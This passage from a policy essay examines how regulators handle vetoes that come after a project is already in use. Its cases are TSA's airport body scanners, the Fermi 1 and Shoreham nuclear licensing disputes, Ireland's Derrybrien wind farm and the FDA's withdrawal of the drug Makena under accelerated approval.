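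In *EPIC v. DHS* both considerations favoured TSA. Skipping public comment entirely was among the most serious procedural mistakes an agency can make, but the judges had found the programme otherwise lawful, so TSA would probably reach the same decision after hearing comments. The other consideration, disruption, is close to what the threshold model calls withdrawal cost, and it had grown with every machine TSA installed. A court order would have affected a handful of trial sites in May 2009, but by July 2011 it would have affected dozens of airports and the officers trained to run the machines there.

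In its opinion, the court did not examine how bad the disruption would have been. Most of the roughly 450 airports in TSA's cost study were still screening passengers without scanners, a fact TSA had used in its defence. But going back to metal detectors would have reopened the gap that the bomber had exploited, and patting down every passenger would have been very slow. The judges may well have been right to let TSA keep using the scanners. Still, when courts weigh disruption, an agency gains by deploying before anyone can sue, whatever its motives. TSA had an obvious reason to hurry after the bombing attempt, and nothing in the record suggests that it hurried in order to win in court.

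Private investment can have the same effect. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. Most of the electric utilities that had challenged the regulation then asked the appeals court to leave it in force, because they had already spent money to comply.

The remedy can also usefully keep a flawed protection in place while the agency repairs it. In 2016, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to leave emission standards for industrial boilers in force while it corrected them, and both industry and environmental groups agreed. Even then, the court conceded that the remedy may "invite prejudicial agency delay". It cited a case in which the Federal Communications Commission had left telephone rules uncorrected for six years, until the judges set a deadline after which the rules would lapse if still uncorrected.

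Stephanie Tatham studied the remedy in a 2014 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States. *Remand Without Vacatur*, the Conference's recommendation based on her work, counts more than seventy D.C. Circuit decisions since 1970 that used it, involving over twenty agencies. That averages fewer than two a year, although the court had come to use the remedy more often. The Conference advised judges to consider, among other things, whether leaving the rule in force would serve the party that had won the case. Leaving a rule in force helps an environmental group that wants a stronger pollution limit and would otherwise have none, but EPIC wanted the scanners off and gained nothing from it.

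The court has since become stricter with agencies that skip a required step. In 2021 it struck down the US Army Corps of Engineers' permission for the Dakota Access oil pipeline to cross federal land, which the Corps had granted without a full environmental study. The judges asked whether the Corps could justify skipping the study, rather than whether it could eventually justify the pipeline. A law review comment, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vacatur and Remand of Dakota Access Pipeline Easement*, argues that this should become the standard approach. Under that approach, TSA would have had a weaker case for keeping the scanners in use in 2011, since the court had rejected every reason TSA gave for not taking comments. But the Dakota Access decision also overturned an order to shut the pipeline down, so the oil kept flowing without a valid permission.

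### How long "promptly" took

EPIC spent the next year trying to make TSA start the public comment process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, the court refused a rehearing in September 2011. In November 2011 and February 2012, it refused motions to enforce its order. A further petition also failed. TSA published the proposed rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2013), on 26 March 2013, twenty months after the decision.

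Comments closed that June. Two years later TSA had not issued a final rule, and in July 2015 a group of organisations asked the court to compel one, as The Rutherford Institute's *Certificate as to Parties, Rulings, and Related Cases* records. In October the court ordered TSA to produce a schedule. TSA issued the final rule on 3 March 2016, within five months of that order and more than four and a half years after the instruction to act promptly. TSA had been working through the comments since 2013, so the schedule may not be the only reason the rule was finished, but it achieved more than the earlier instruction had.

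The delay did TSA little harm. The scanners kept running, and by 2016 TSA had about 793 of them at nearly 157 airports. It also did not have to pay EPIC's legal fees, because the court ruled in February 2012 that TSA's position on notice and comment, though wrong, had been "substantially justified". TSA later cited that ruling as a sign that skipping the comments had been reasonable.

EPIC challenged the final rule on 2 May 2016, the day it took effect. The court combined the case with one brought by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and ruled for TSA on 26 May 2017.

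### What the comments changed

TSA received thousands of comments. It reported that "many" opposed the scanners over effectiveness, privacy, health, cost and civil liberties. It also reported that "a number" expressed general support. Some supporters had metal implants that set off metal detectors, and preferred a quick scan to a pat-down on every trip.

| | Practice in July 2011 | Position under the 2016 rule | Main source of the change |
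|---|---|---|---|
| Role of scanners | Primary screening | Primary screening | No change |
| What the officer sees | Picture of the passenger's body | Same generic outline for everyone | Congress, 2012 |
| Type of machine in use | Millimetre wave and X-ray backscatter | Millimetre wave only | Congress's software requirement |
| Choosing a pat-down | Open to any passenger | "Generally" open | Department policy |
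| Definition of a scanner in the regulation | None | Definition taken from the 2012 statute | Court order and comments |

Passengers gained most from the new software, which marks suspicious areas on a generic outline so nobody looks at a picture of the passenger's body. Congress required it in 2012. TSA removed the machines that couldn't run it, including all the backscatter ones, and by 16 May 2013 every remaining scanner had it. The public comment period had more than five weeks left at that point.

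The comments did change the wording of the regulation. TSA had proposed to define the scanners as technology for detecting "concealed anomalies" without physical contact, and commenters objected that this was vague enough to cover almost anything. TSA instead adopted the definition and the software requirement that Congress had already put in the statute, so passengers gained little new protection. The new definition still includes X-ray backscatter machines, so TSA could bring them back if they ran the software. The European Union allows only scanners that don't use ionising radiation such as X-rays.

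Commenters also persuaded TSA to estimate how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to pay for themselves. TSA put their total cost from 2008 to 2017 at about $2.1 billion and calculated that they would break even by preventing one attack every 5 to 24 years, depending on the size of the aircraft and counting only the main direct losses. The estimate helps readers judge the spending, but it doesn't show whether the scanners prevent attacks at that rate. The Mercatus Center's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment on the proposed rule, had complained that TSA's economic analysis read as an attempt to justify a choice the agency had already made. By the time TSA issued the final rule, more than eight of the ten years in the calculation had passed, so much of the $2.1 billion had already been spent.

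Passengers ended up with a weaker right to refuse a scan than they had in 2011. After the comment period, the government changed its policy to let TSA require some passengers to go through a scanner, so the final rule describes the pat-down as "generally" available. The court had relied on every passenger's right to refuse a scan when it found the programme constitutional in 2011. TSA responds, correctly, that software has since made scans much less intrusive.

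### TSA's defence of the scanners

TSA maintained that no other machine could find both metallic and non-metallic threats, explosive or not, under a passenger's clothes. Metal detectors miss plastic explosives. Swabs and sniffer dogs detect only explosives, so they miss guns and ceramic knives, and swabbing every passenger would take too long. A pat-down can find all of these, but it is slower and many people consider it more intrusive. Some commenters wanted scanners used only as a second check on passengers who set off the metal detector. TSA replied that a non-metallic bomb would not set off the detector, so the person carrying it would never be scanned.

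This is a reasonable case for scanners if they work well, but commenters could not check whether they did. Several asked for detection and false-alarm rates, and TSA replied that much of this information was classified. One cited a 2010 GAO report that found it unclear whether a scanner would have caught the Christmas Day bomb. TSA answered that the report made no recommendation about using scanners, which does not settle whether one would have caught the bomb.

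TSA also pointed to signs of public acceptance. Polls favoured the scanners, and only about 1% of passengers had chosen a pat-down between 2009 and 2013. A privacy group objected that people may pick the scanner only because it is quicker or less unpleasant than a pat-down, and the 1% figure doesn't show whether they also approve of it.

The public probably would not have rejected the scanners if TSA had asked first, given the polls, the bombing attempt and the pressure from Congress for better detection, although some commenters believed it would have. But earlier comments might have changed which machines TSA bought. Privacy groups were objecting to the body images in 2009, when TSA had only a few dozen scanners. A rulemaking then could have made privacy software a condition of purchase, and TSA might have avoided buying backscatter machines that it later had to remove.

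## Built first, licensed later: nuclear reactors and an Irish wind farm

Congress had not planned for TSA to install hundreds of scanners before asking the public about them, but for decades US law deliberately let companies build a nuclear reactor first and apply for permission to run it afterwards. The decision on that permission still came before deployment, because a reactor without a licence stays off. A finished reactor waiting for its licence has cost a great deal of money, but nobody relies on it yet, so it is a good test of whether spending alone can weaken a veto.

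### Two findings about one reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company applied for a construction permit, built the reactor, and then applied for an operating licence. Both applications went to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. The first contested application under the Act led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

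In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied for a permit to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a reactor that turns non-fissionable uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's own safety advisers reported on whether the reactor would be safe, and the Court later described their report as "at best noncommittal". The AEC issued the permit that August without a public hearing. Three trade unions objected, and after long hearings the AEC confirmed the permit in 1959.

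The AEC had made only a provisional finding. Its regulations let it issue a construction permit on incomplete information if it knew enough for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. Before licensing operation, it would have to find that the finished reactor gave the public adequate protection. The unions argued that the AEC had to make this firmer finding before construction began, and an appeals court agreed in 1960. In its opinion, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces, the court called it "plainly probable, in a high degree" that a company with a construction permit would get its operating licence.

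The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, for the majority, reasoned that the Act set out separate steps and that reactor technology was changing fast, so engineers might solve during construction a problem that had looked unsolvable in 1956. He also pointed out that industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company might spend large sums and then be refused a licence, and that Congress had left the bill unchanged. The company and the government conceded that the AEC could not lawfully consider the investment when it ruled on the licence. The company was building at its own risk, and the Court would not assume that officials would break the law by taking its investment into account.

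Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not believe that the AEC would make the second decision freely. After a company had spent millions, Douglas wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this partly to the wish to rescue the investment and partly to officials' fear of embarrassment: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He also quoted the AEC's admission that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

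Both opinions relied on Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had proposed a 1954 amendment barring construction permits until the full licensing procedure was complete. Humphrey withdrew the amendment after the bill's manager said it was unnecessary. Douglas took the exchange to mean that Congress wanted the safety question settled first, while Brennan thought it concerned only hearings and notices. Humphrey agreed with Douglas on the practical point, as he expected "considerable pressure, and justifiably so" to license a finished reactor.

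The word "justifiably" is fair, and it doesn't depend on the sunk-cost mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reactor's electricity is worth 100, that building it costs 60, and that it will do harm of 1,000 if it turns out to be dangerous. Before construction, the project offers a net benefit of 40, so an even-handed reviewer refuses it if the chance of danger is above 4%. After construction, the 60 is spent whether or not the reactor runs, so the same reviewer weighs the harm against the full 100 and refuses only above 10%. If the chance of danger is 7%, the reviewer would refuse to let the reactor be built but would let it run if it already existed.

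The legal standard ruled out that reasoning because it required adequate protection of the public, however cheap the remaining electricity had become. Two-step licensing would put only the company's money at risk if officials applied the standard strictly, and Brennan and Douglas disagreed about whether they would.

The AEC granted Fermi 1 its licence, and the reactor first ran in August 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. The reactor had been running well below full power because its output was being raised in steps, one of the safeguards Brennan had listed. The low power probably limited the damage. The reactor restarted in 1970, and in 1972 its owners decided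 to close it permanently.

As Douglas had feared, the AEC never used its second veto. The investment may have swayed the agency, or it may have judged the finished design safe on the evidence and been wrong about one part. One reactor isn't enough evidence to tell which.

### Shoreham

The Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York, put the second veto under much greater strain. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had planned to build it for $75 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*, LILCO completed the plant in 1984, more than ten years late and almost 75 times over budget.

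In 1979, while LILCO was still building Shoreham, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing from the AEC, then began to require detailed emergency plans for the area around each plant. A utility had to prepare an evacuation plan and test it in an exercise, in which local officials normally took part (Roberts, 1986, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*). Suffolk County, where the plant stood, refused to take part. In February 1983 the county asked the NRC to end the licensing proceeding, a request that LILCO (1983) opposed. New York State and the town of Southampton also withdrew their support, arguing that nobody could safely evacuate the area.

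Neither the county nor the state could legally refuse the reactor a licence on safety grounds, because federal law reserves reactor safety to the NRC. But they controlled the police and roads that an evacuation would need, and the county lost very little by withholding them. LILCO, meanwhile, was paying interest on a plant that earned nothing. Delay usually helps the operator of a running system, but here it helped the opponents, because the reactor stayed off during the dispute.

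LILCO wrote its own evacuation plan, and in late 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a utility could assume state and local governments would cooperate in a real emergency. The change was defensible because a sheriff who boycotts an exercise is unlikely to ignore an actual accident, and the old rule in effect let any county veto a federal decision. But police who have never practised a plan will carry it out less well. In April 1989 the NRC licensed Shoreham to run at full power. It had changed the rule that was blocking a finished plant's licence, which is close to what Douglas predicted an agency in that position would do.

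The NRC's licence came too late to matter, because LILCO had agreed six weeks earlier to transfer the plant to the state for one dollar, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. New York had already created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority, with power to buy LILCO's assets and close the plant, as the New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* describes. Public anger at LILCO had grown after a 1985 storm left parts of eastern Long Island without power for up to two weeks.

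The county's refusal to plan is only part of the reason Shoreham never opened, though it is often given as the whole reason. Richard Kessel, who chaired the new authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal. The county and state delayed the reactor for about six years by refusing to plan, but the NRC found a way around the refusal, so they then needed to buy the plant to stop it.

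LILCO put the cost of building Shoreham at $5.6 billion. It sold the plant for one dollar, but the settlement let it recover much of the cost through higher electricity rates and tax write-offs. In 1998 the authority took over LILCO's network and much of its debt, so Long Islanders kept paying for the plant through their bills. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the cost of decommissioning at nearly $1 billion, while a common figure for the dismantling work is $186 million.

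A county's refusal to take part in emergency planning kept the unlicensed reactor at Shoreham off, but a similar refusal did not shut down a reactor already supplying electricity at Indian Point, north of New York City. Rockland County, which lies within that reactor's evacuation zone, withdrew from emergency planning in the early 1980s, and in 1983 the NRC let the reactor keep running. The state's role also differed, since it helped with planning at Indian Point and opposed it at Shoreham.

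### Testing at 5% power

The NRC could let LILCO test the reactor at up to 5% of full power before granting a full licence. Testing let engineers find faults early and shortened the delay before full-power operation if the full licence arrived. At such low power, the reactor holds far less of the short-lived radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous, so the NRC did not require a complete evacuation plan for the tests.

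In 1984 Suffolk County and the State of New York opposed LILCO's motions for low-power testing. The testing posed little danger in itself, but they had good reason to care about it. Before a reactor first runs, its fuel can be resold and its steel is ordinary steel. Running it even briefly makes both radioactive, so closing the plant then requires a nuclear clean-up. Low-power testing therefore raises the withdrawal cost before anybody has decided whether the plant should operate.

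LILCO also needed an exemption, because its emergency diesel generators had failed in testing and it wanted to rely on substitute power sources. The NRC's licensing board ruled on the request in October 1984. It considered, among other circumstances, the stage of the plant's life and the utility's financial or economic hardship (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984). In 1961 the government had assured the Supreme Court that the regulator could not consider a company's investment at all when deciding on a final operating licence. The board did not break that assurance, because this exemption was for limited tests. But it could now lawfully take the money spent into account, one stage earlier than the decision Brennan had been asked to consider.

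LILCO received its low-power licence in July 1985 and ran the tests. The county and the governor had sued, arguing that the NRC should first have studied the environmental effects of testing a plant that might never get a full licence. In March 1987 the appeals court dismissed the case as moot because the tests had already taken place, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987) records. Groups that later sued over EPA's interim rules lost in the same way.

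The tests did not save the plant. Shoreham ran for the equivalent of about two days at full power, and the state authority later paid a Pennsylvania utility about $45 million to take the slightly used fuel, less than 1% of what the plant cost to build. The opponents were right that testing would make closure more expensive, but the increase was too small to change the state's decision. Closing the plant would have been harder after a year at full power, because customers would have come to depend on the electricity.

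### One licence before construction

The nuclear industry concluded from plants like Shoreham that nobody should have to finish a reactor before learning whether it may run. The NRC created a combined construction and operating licence in April 1989, the same month it licensed Shoreham, and Congress confirmed the arrangement in 1992.

An applicant for a combined licence submits an essentially complete design, a site and an emergency plan before starting the main construction. Opponents can contest all of these at a hearing. If the NRC approves the application, the licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, along with the result the finished plant must achieve in each. After construction, the company may load fuel once the NRC finds that the plant has achieved every result.

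Making the decision earlier answers much of Douglas's objection. The regulator judges the design while refusal would still cost little, and a county that plans to boycott evacuation planning has to reveal this before the utility borrows billions. The earlier decision also removes Brennan's main reason for the split, because companies now have to settle the design first.

Critics say the public lost its second chance to object. Under the old system, opponents could challenge a reactor's safety at the operating stage on any grounds, including something learned during construction. Under the new one, they get a hearing at that stage only if they show that the plant has missed, or will miss, an item on the list, and that the failure would endanger the public. Someone with other concerns, such as new evidence about earthquakes, can petition the NRC to act but has no right to a hearing. The Nuclear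 Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, challenged the scheme in court. It won before a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit in 1990 but lost before the full court in 1992.

The objection arose in practice in February 2012, when the NRC approved the first combined licences, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan had happened less than a year earlier, and the NRC was still working out what to change. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against, because the licences did not require the company to make the Fukushima improvements before the reactors ran. The majority replied in effect that the NRC could order improvements later, as it does for every reactor. The NRC does have that power, but using it then means acting against a company that already has permission to operate.

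Shoreham shows the same difficulty. LILCO began building the plant in 1973, and the stricter evacuation rules came in 1980. If LILCO had received a combined licence in 1973, it would already have had permission to run the plant when the rules changed. The NRC would have had to revoke that permission, which it declined to do at Indian Point. Early decisions are easier to enforce, but they can't account for what people learn in the following ten years.

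### Derrybrien

In Ireland, a late review stopped the Derrybrien wind farm after it had been running for about sixteen years. The farm stood on a mountain bog in County Galway, where the peat was up to 5.5 metres deep. Planners approved the first 46 turbines in March 1998. European law required an environmental impact assessment before the authorities approved any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. The developer's environmental statements did not examine whether the soil was stable.

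On 16 October 2003, the bog gave way during construction. About 250,000 tonnes of material moved downhill, according to The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm’s 70 turbines*. Peat polluted the river below and killed about 50,000 fish. The permission for the first two phases had just expired, and the authorities renewed it in November. Work resumed in 2004 without a new assessment, and the wind farm was operating by 2006.

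The European Commission took Ireland to court. Ireland argued that European rules in 1998 had not listed wind farms among the projects needing assessment, and that no assessment could have predicted the landslide because the builders' methods had caused it. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), the judges replied that the rules did list peat extraction and road building, and that the turbines could not be built without them. They called soil stability "fundamental when excavation is intended".

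The judgment also dealt with an Irish procedure called retention permission, which let developers obtain approval for something they had already built. It had the same effect as ordinary permission, and Ireland accepted that its use was common. The judges saw that developers who could count on it had little reason to ask for an assessment first. They did not ban late approval, but they attached two conditions:

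- The procedure must not give anyone an opportunity to get round the European rules or avoid applying them.
- It must remain the exception.

A country that has missed an assessment must also correct the failure, for example by suspending or revoking the permission while it carries one out. The judges added that a late assessment is not equivalent to one made beforehand.

### Twelve years and €17 million

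Ireland responded by creating "substitute consent", a new procedure for exceptional cases. Derrybrien's owner, a subsidiary of the state-controlled electricity company ESB, did not apply, and the authorities did not make it do so. Ireland proposed an informal assessment instead but could not agree on one with the Commission, according to a statement to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021). The Commission went back to court more than nine years after the first judgment (ClientEarth, *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures*).

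This time the Court of Justice of the European Union could impose penalties, and its *Judgment in Case C-261/18 Commission v Ireland* (2019) ordered Ireland to pay €5 million at once and €15,000 a day until it complied. Ireland had argued that the permissions were final and that the owner was entitled to rely on them. The court answered that a permission does not become lawful merely because the time for challenging it has run out. The late assessment had to cover the damage since the wind farm was completed as well as its future effects, and it could lead the authorities to change or withdraw the permission.

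Ireland had delayed for eleven years without penalty. According to Coimisiún Pleanála's *Case reference* (2022), ESB's subsidiary applied for substitute consent on 21 August 2020, just over nine months after the judges imposed the fines. In June that year, the county council had ordered it to apply.

The test for approval was changing at the same time. Ireland's highest court had just ruled that the substitute consent law was inconsistent with European law because it did not properly limit approval to exceptional cases, as The Irish Times reported in *Supreme Court rules substitute consent inconsistent with EU environmental law*. Parliament amended the law that December, requiring the national planning board, An Bord Pleanála, to satisfy itself that exceptional circumstances justified approval.

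*Inspector's Addendum Report*, by the board's inspector, Mc Bride, sets out each side's arguments about that. The owner argued that it had acted in good faith on permissions nobody had successfully challenged, that the council had never taken enforcement action, and that it had largely repaired the damage from the landslide. Objectors relied on a review that Arcadis, a consultancy, did for the European Commission. Arcadis found parts of the late assessment sound, including its work on noise. But it thought the assessment paid too little attention to the danger of further peat slides and to ways of dismantling the site, and gave too little detail on several species in its description of the original wildlife. Nobody can survey a bog's original state after construction has begun, which is one reason a late assessment is worth less than an early one.

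The inspector recommended approval and the council did not object, but the board refused consent on 4 February 2022. It found the effects of the landslide "clear, profound and unacceptable" and was "not satisfied that exceptional circumstances exist" (Galway Daily, *Substitute consent refused for controversial Derrybrien wind farm*). ESB stopped the turbines, and in March it announced that it would decommission all 70 (ESB, 2022).

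The refusal also counted as compliance, so the daily fines ended on the day of the decision, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland no longer being fined €15,000 per day over wind farm*. By then Ireland had paid €15.98 million, the figure a minister gave the Oireachtas (2022), and owed a final €1.245 million, for a total of about €17.2 million. The fines forced Ireland to hold the review but did not dictate its result, since an approval after a proper assessment could also have ended them.

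Closing Derrybrien was not obviously a good decision. Closing it in 2022 could not bring back the fish that died in 2003, and the country lost 59.5 megawatts of working wind power. Removing turbines from deep peat could also cause another slide. A reviewer who counted only future gains and losses, as in the threshold model, might well have kept the turbines running under strict conditions.

The best argument for refusal is that it deters other developers. If a large project could cause serious damage, run for sixteen years and then be approved retrospectively, the next developer would learn that it could gain by skipping the assessment. Losing a working wind farm is a heavy loss to accept for the sake of deterrence, and this developer had obtained the permissions that Ireland told it to obtain. But Ireland controlled both the developer and the planning system, so the loss fell largely on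 the state that had broken the rule.

### What Shoreham and Derrybrien had in common

The bodies that stopped these two projects had not promoted them. Suffolk County had never licensed Shoreham and had no reputation to protect by opening it. Derrybrien is less clear-cut, because the Irish planning system had approved the wind farm, but the pressure for a new decision came from a court in Luxembourg that had no part in the original one. By contrast, the AEC judged a reactor it had allowed at Fermi 1, and TSA ran the review of its own scanners.

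Delay also hurt both operators. LILCO paid interest on an idle plant, and each day without a decision cost Ireland €15,000. The court that ordered TSA to act "promptly" set no penalty for delay, and TSA took almost five years.

Both reviewers had a standard that the result had to meet, which Judge Breyer found missing from NEPA. The NRC could not license Shoreham without an acceptable evacuation plan, and the Irish board could not approve Derrybrien without exceptional circumstances. TSA, by contrast, only had to read the comments and reply. The Shoreham standard proved weaker than the Irish one because the NRC could, and did, rewrite it.

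Finally, neither closure caused power cuts. No customers relied on Shoreham, and Derrybrien accounted for about 1% of the island's wind capacity. Shoreham had already cost an enormous amount, but the state spread that cost over decades of electricity bills. Without that arrangement, LILCO would have had a strong reason to use the licence that the NRC had just given it.

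## Drugs approved early and tested afterwards

Irish officials had to create a late review for Derrybrien once the wind farm was running, but for some medicines the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) plans the late review before the first sale. Under its accelerated approval scheme, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better on it, but the company must then run another trial to find out whether they do. If this confirmatory trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval. Because the company accepts these terms in advance, a late veto ought to be easier to use than almost anywhere else.

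### Approval on an indirect measure

For an ordinary approval, FDA usually wants evidence of a direct benefit, such as longer survival or fewer symptoms, which can take years to collect. During the AIDS crisis, patients were dying while they waited, and in 1992 FDA began to accept faster, indirect measures. An indirect measure, such as how often a cancer drug shrinks tumours, has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) contrasts such measures with cholesterol, which FDA accepts for ordinary approvals because a large body of evidence links lower cholesterol to less heart disease.

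An indirect measure can also miss harm. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found that patients lived no longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment.

The drug stays on sale until the confirmatory trial has results, so the company loses no sales if the trial is delayed. Trials also run late for innocent reasons. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo. BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and in a drug's ownership among the main causes of delay.

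### Makena

On 3 February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. The evidence came mainly from a trial of 463 women. About 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier, but the FDA judged that longer pregnancies were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies.

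Researchers had begun the confirmatory trial in 2009, and it took about nine years. Many American doctors already regarded the drug as standard care, so most of the volunteers came from other countries, including Russia and Ukraine. The researchers randomly assigned 1,708 women to the drug or a placebo, then compared how often each group gave birth before 35 weeks and how often their newborns died or became seriously ill.

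In March 2019 the maker reported that the drug had failed on both measures in the second trial. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo. Among the babies, 5.6% in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group died or had one of the listed illnesses. The trial therefore neither confirmed the benefit to babies nor reproduced the longer pregnancies on which FDA had based the approval.

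In October 2019, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw Makena. The seven wanted to keep it on sale while the company ran another trial. The FDA's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Maker reports the failed trial | March 2019 | – |
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | October 2020 | 19 |
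| FDA grants a hearing | August 2021 | 10 |
| Hearing takes place | October 2022 | 14 |
| FDA withdraws the drug | April 2023 | 6 |

Makena stayed on sale for four years and one month after the failed trial, and for twelve years in all. Much of the delay fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the procedure itself was also slow. The FDA separated the officials who proposed withdrawal from those who would decide on it, and its acting commissioner recused herself because she had already worked on the case. The hearing officer, Celia Witten, spent more than a year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions and choosing advisers with the right expertise.

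*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records three votes from the 2022 hearing. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial of Makena had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that the drug prevented preterm birth. They then voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale during another trial. The margin was wider than in 2019, but nine of the sixteen people on the 2022 panel were temporary members, so the votes don't show that the original advisers had changed their minds.

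### The arguments for keeping Makena on sale

Covis, which had taken over Makena's maker during the dispute, accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that it had enrolled the wrong women. These women had a lower risk of preterm birth than those in the first trial, and differed from them in race, education and medical history. FDA staff found no good evidence that the drug had worked better in higher-risk groups in either trial.

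Covis then picked out 87 of the 1,708 women as being at higher risk and reported a benefit for them on a measure it had chosen after the trial. It described this analysis as "hypothesis generating" and offered to restrict sales to women like these while it ran a new study. When researchers search enough small groups after a trial has failed, some are likely to show a benefit by chance.

Several patient and medical groups supported Covis because preterm birth is especially common among Black women, who would have no approved alternative. Witten accepted the need but replied that nobody had shown that the drug worked in any group. An ineffective drug could also discourage companies from developing a better one. Covis warned that pharmacies would mix their own versions under weaker quality controls. Witten doubted that anyone could predict this, since use of the treatment had already fallen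 by 45% after researchers published the second trial.

Covis said a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale, but most of the advisers expected that it would be harder. The patient representative said that if she were offered a place in a trial while the drug was on the market, "I would find a way to get it." Witten noticed that the proposed randomised trial would again measure the length of pregnancy, so even a successful trial would not have confirmed that babies benefited.

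The company also argued for leniency by citing Iressa, a lung cancer drug that FDA had left on sale after a failed trial. Iressa kept its original approval for almost nine years, according to *Withdrawn*, FDA's list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval.

FDA could withdraw Makena because the trial had failed to confirm a benefit. The adviser who abstained in 2022 pointed out that the trials had not shown the drug to be ineffective either, but the law did not require FDA to show that. Critics of a product already on sale usually have to prove the case against it, whereas accelerated approval leaves the burden of proof on the maker. Under the statute, however, FDA "may" withdraw such a drug, so the company could still argue about whether it should.

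The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic applications on 6 April 2023, with immediate effect (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before formally forced a drug approved early off the market. In 2011 it had withdrawn Avastin's approval for breast cancer over the maker's objections, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

Withdrawing Makena, a drug with no demonstrated benefit and several known side effects, should have done little harm. FDA also had a clear standard, and its advisers supported withdrawal. Yet the company could keep selling the drug for 30 months after FDA formally proposed withdrawal, just by using the procedure available to it.

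### How many trials run late

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of FDA's parent department, HHS, counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Of these, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were five to twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

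The 35 late cases were about one in eight of all accelerated approvals. The often-quoted "one third" is their share of approvals with unfinished trials. Defending the agency's record, an FDA official told Citeline that only 6% of products approved at least ten years earlier were still on sale without confirmation (*US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*). Some of these were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which researchers can't test on patients unless there is an outbreak.

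More recent figures suggest shorter delays. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. The inspector general's earlier count of 35 was of drug applications rather than individual requirements, so the two totals are only roughly comparable.

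Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, the largest recent count of outcomes, covers 344 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2024. FDA had converted 189 to full approval, 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 remained unresolved. Most of the unresolved approvals were less than five years old. For cancer drugs, withdrawal came a median of 3.8 years after approval, and it took longer in some other fields.

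Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the time to withdrawal for cancer uses fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. The dates on the FDA's list suggest it grouped drugs by year of approval, which would exaggerate the improvement. A drug approved in 2020 can't yet have spent nine years on the market, so any slow withdrawals of drugs approved in the later period are still missing from the average.

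### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the scheme on 29 December 2022, three months before the Makena decision. The law gave FDA more power at each stage of a drug's progress:

- Before approval, FDA may require the company to have its confirmatory trial under way. FDA's later guidance says that the company should have begun enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and shown progress towards it.
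- During the trial, the company must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year. Failing to pursue the trial diligently became an offence in itself.
- If the trial fails, FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure. The company gets an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. FDA no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that took two years to arrange for Makena.

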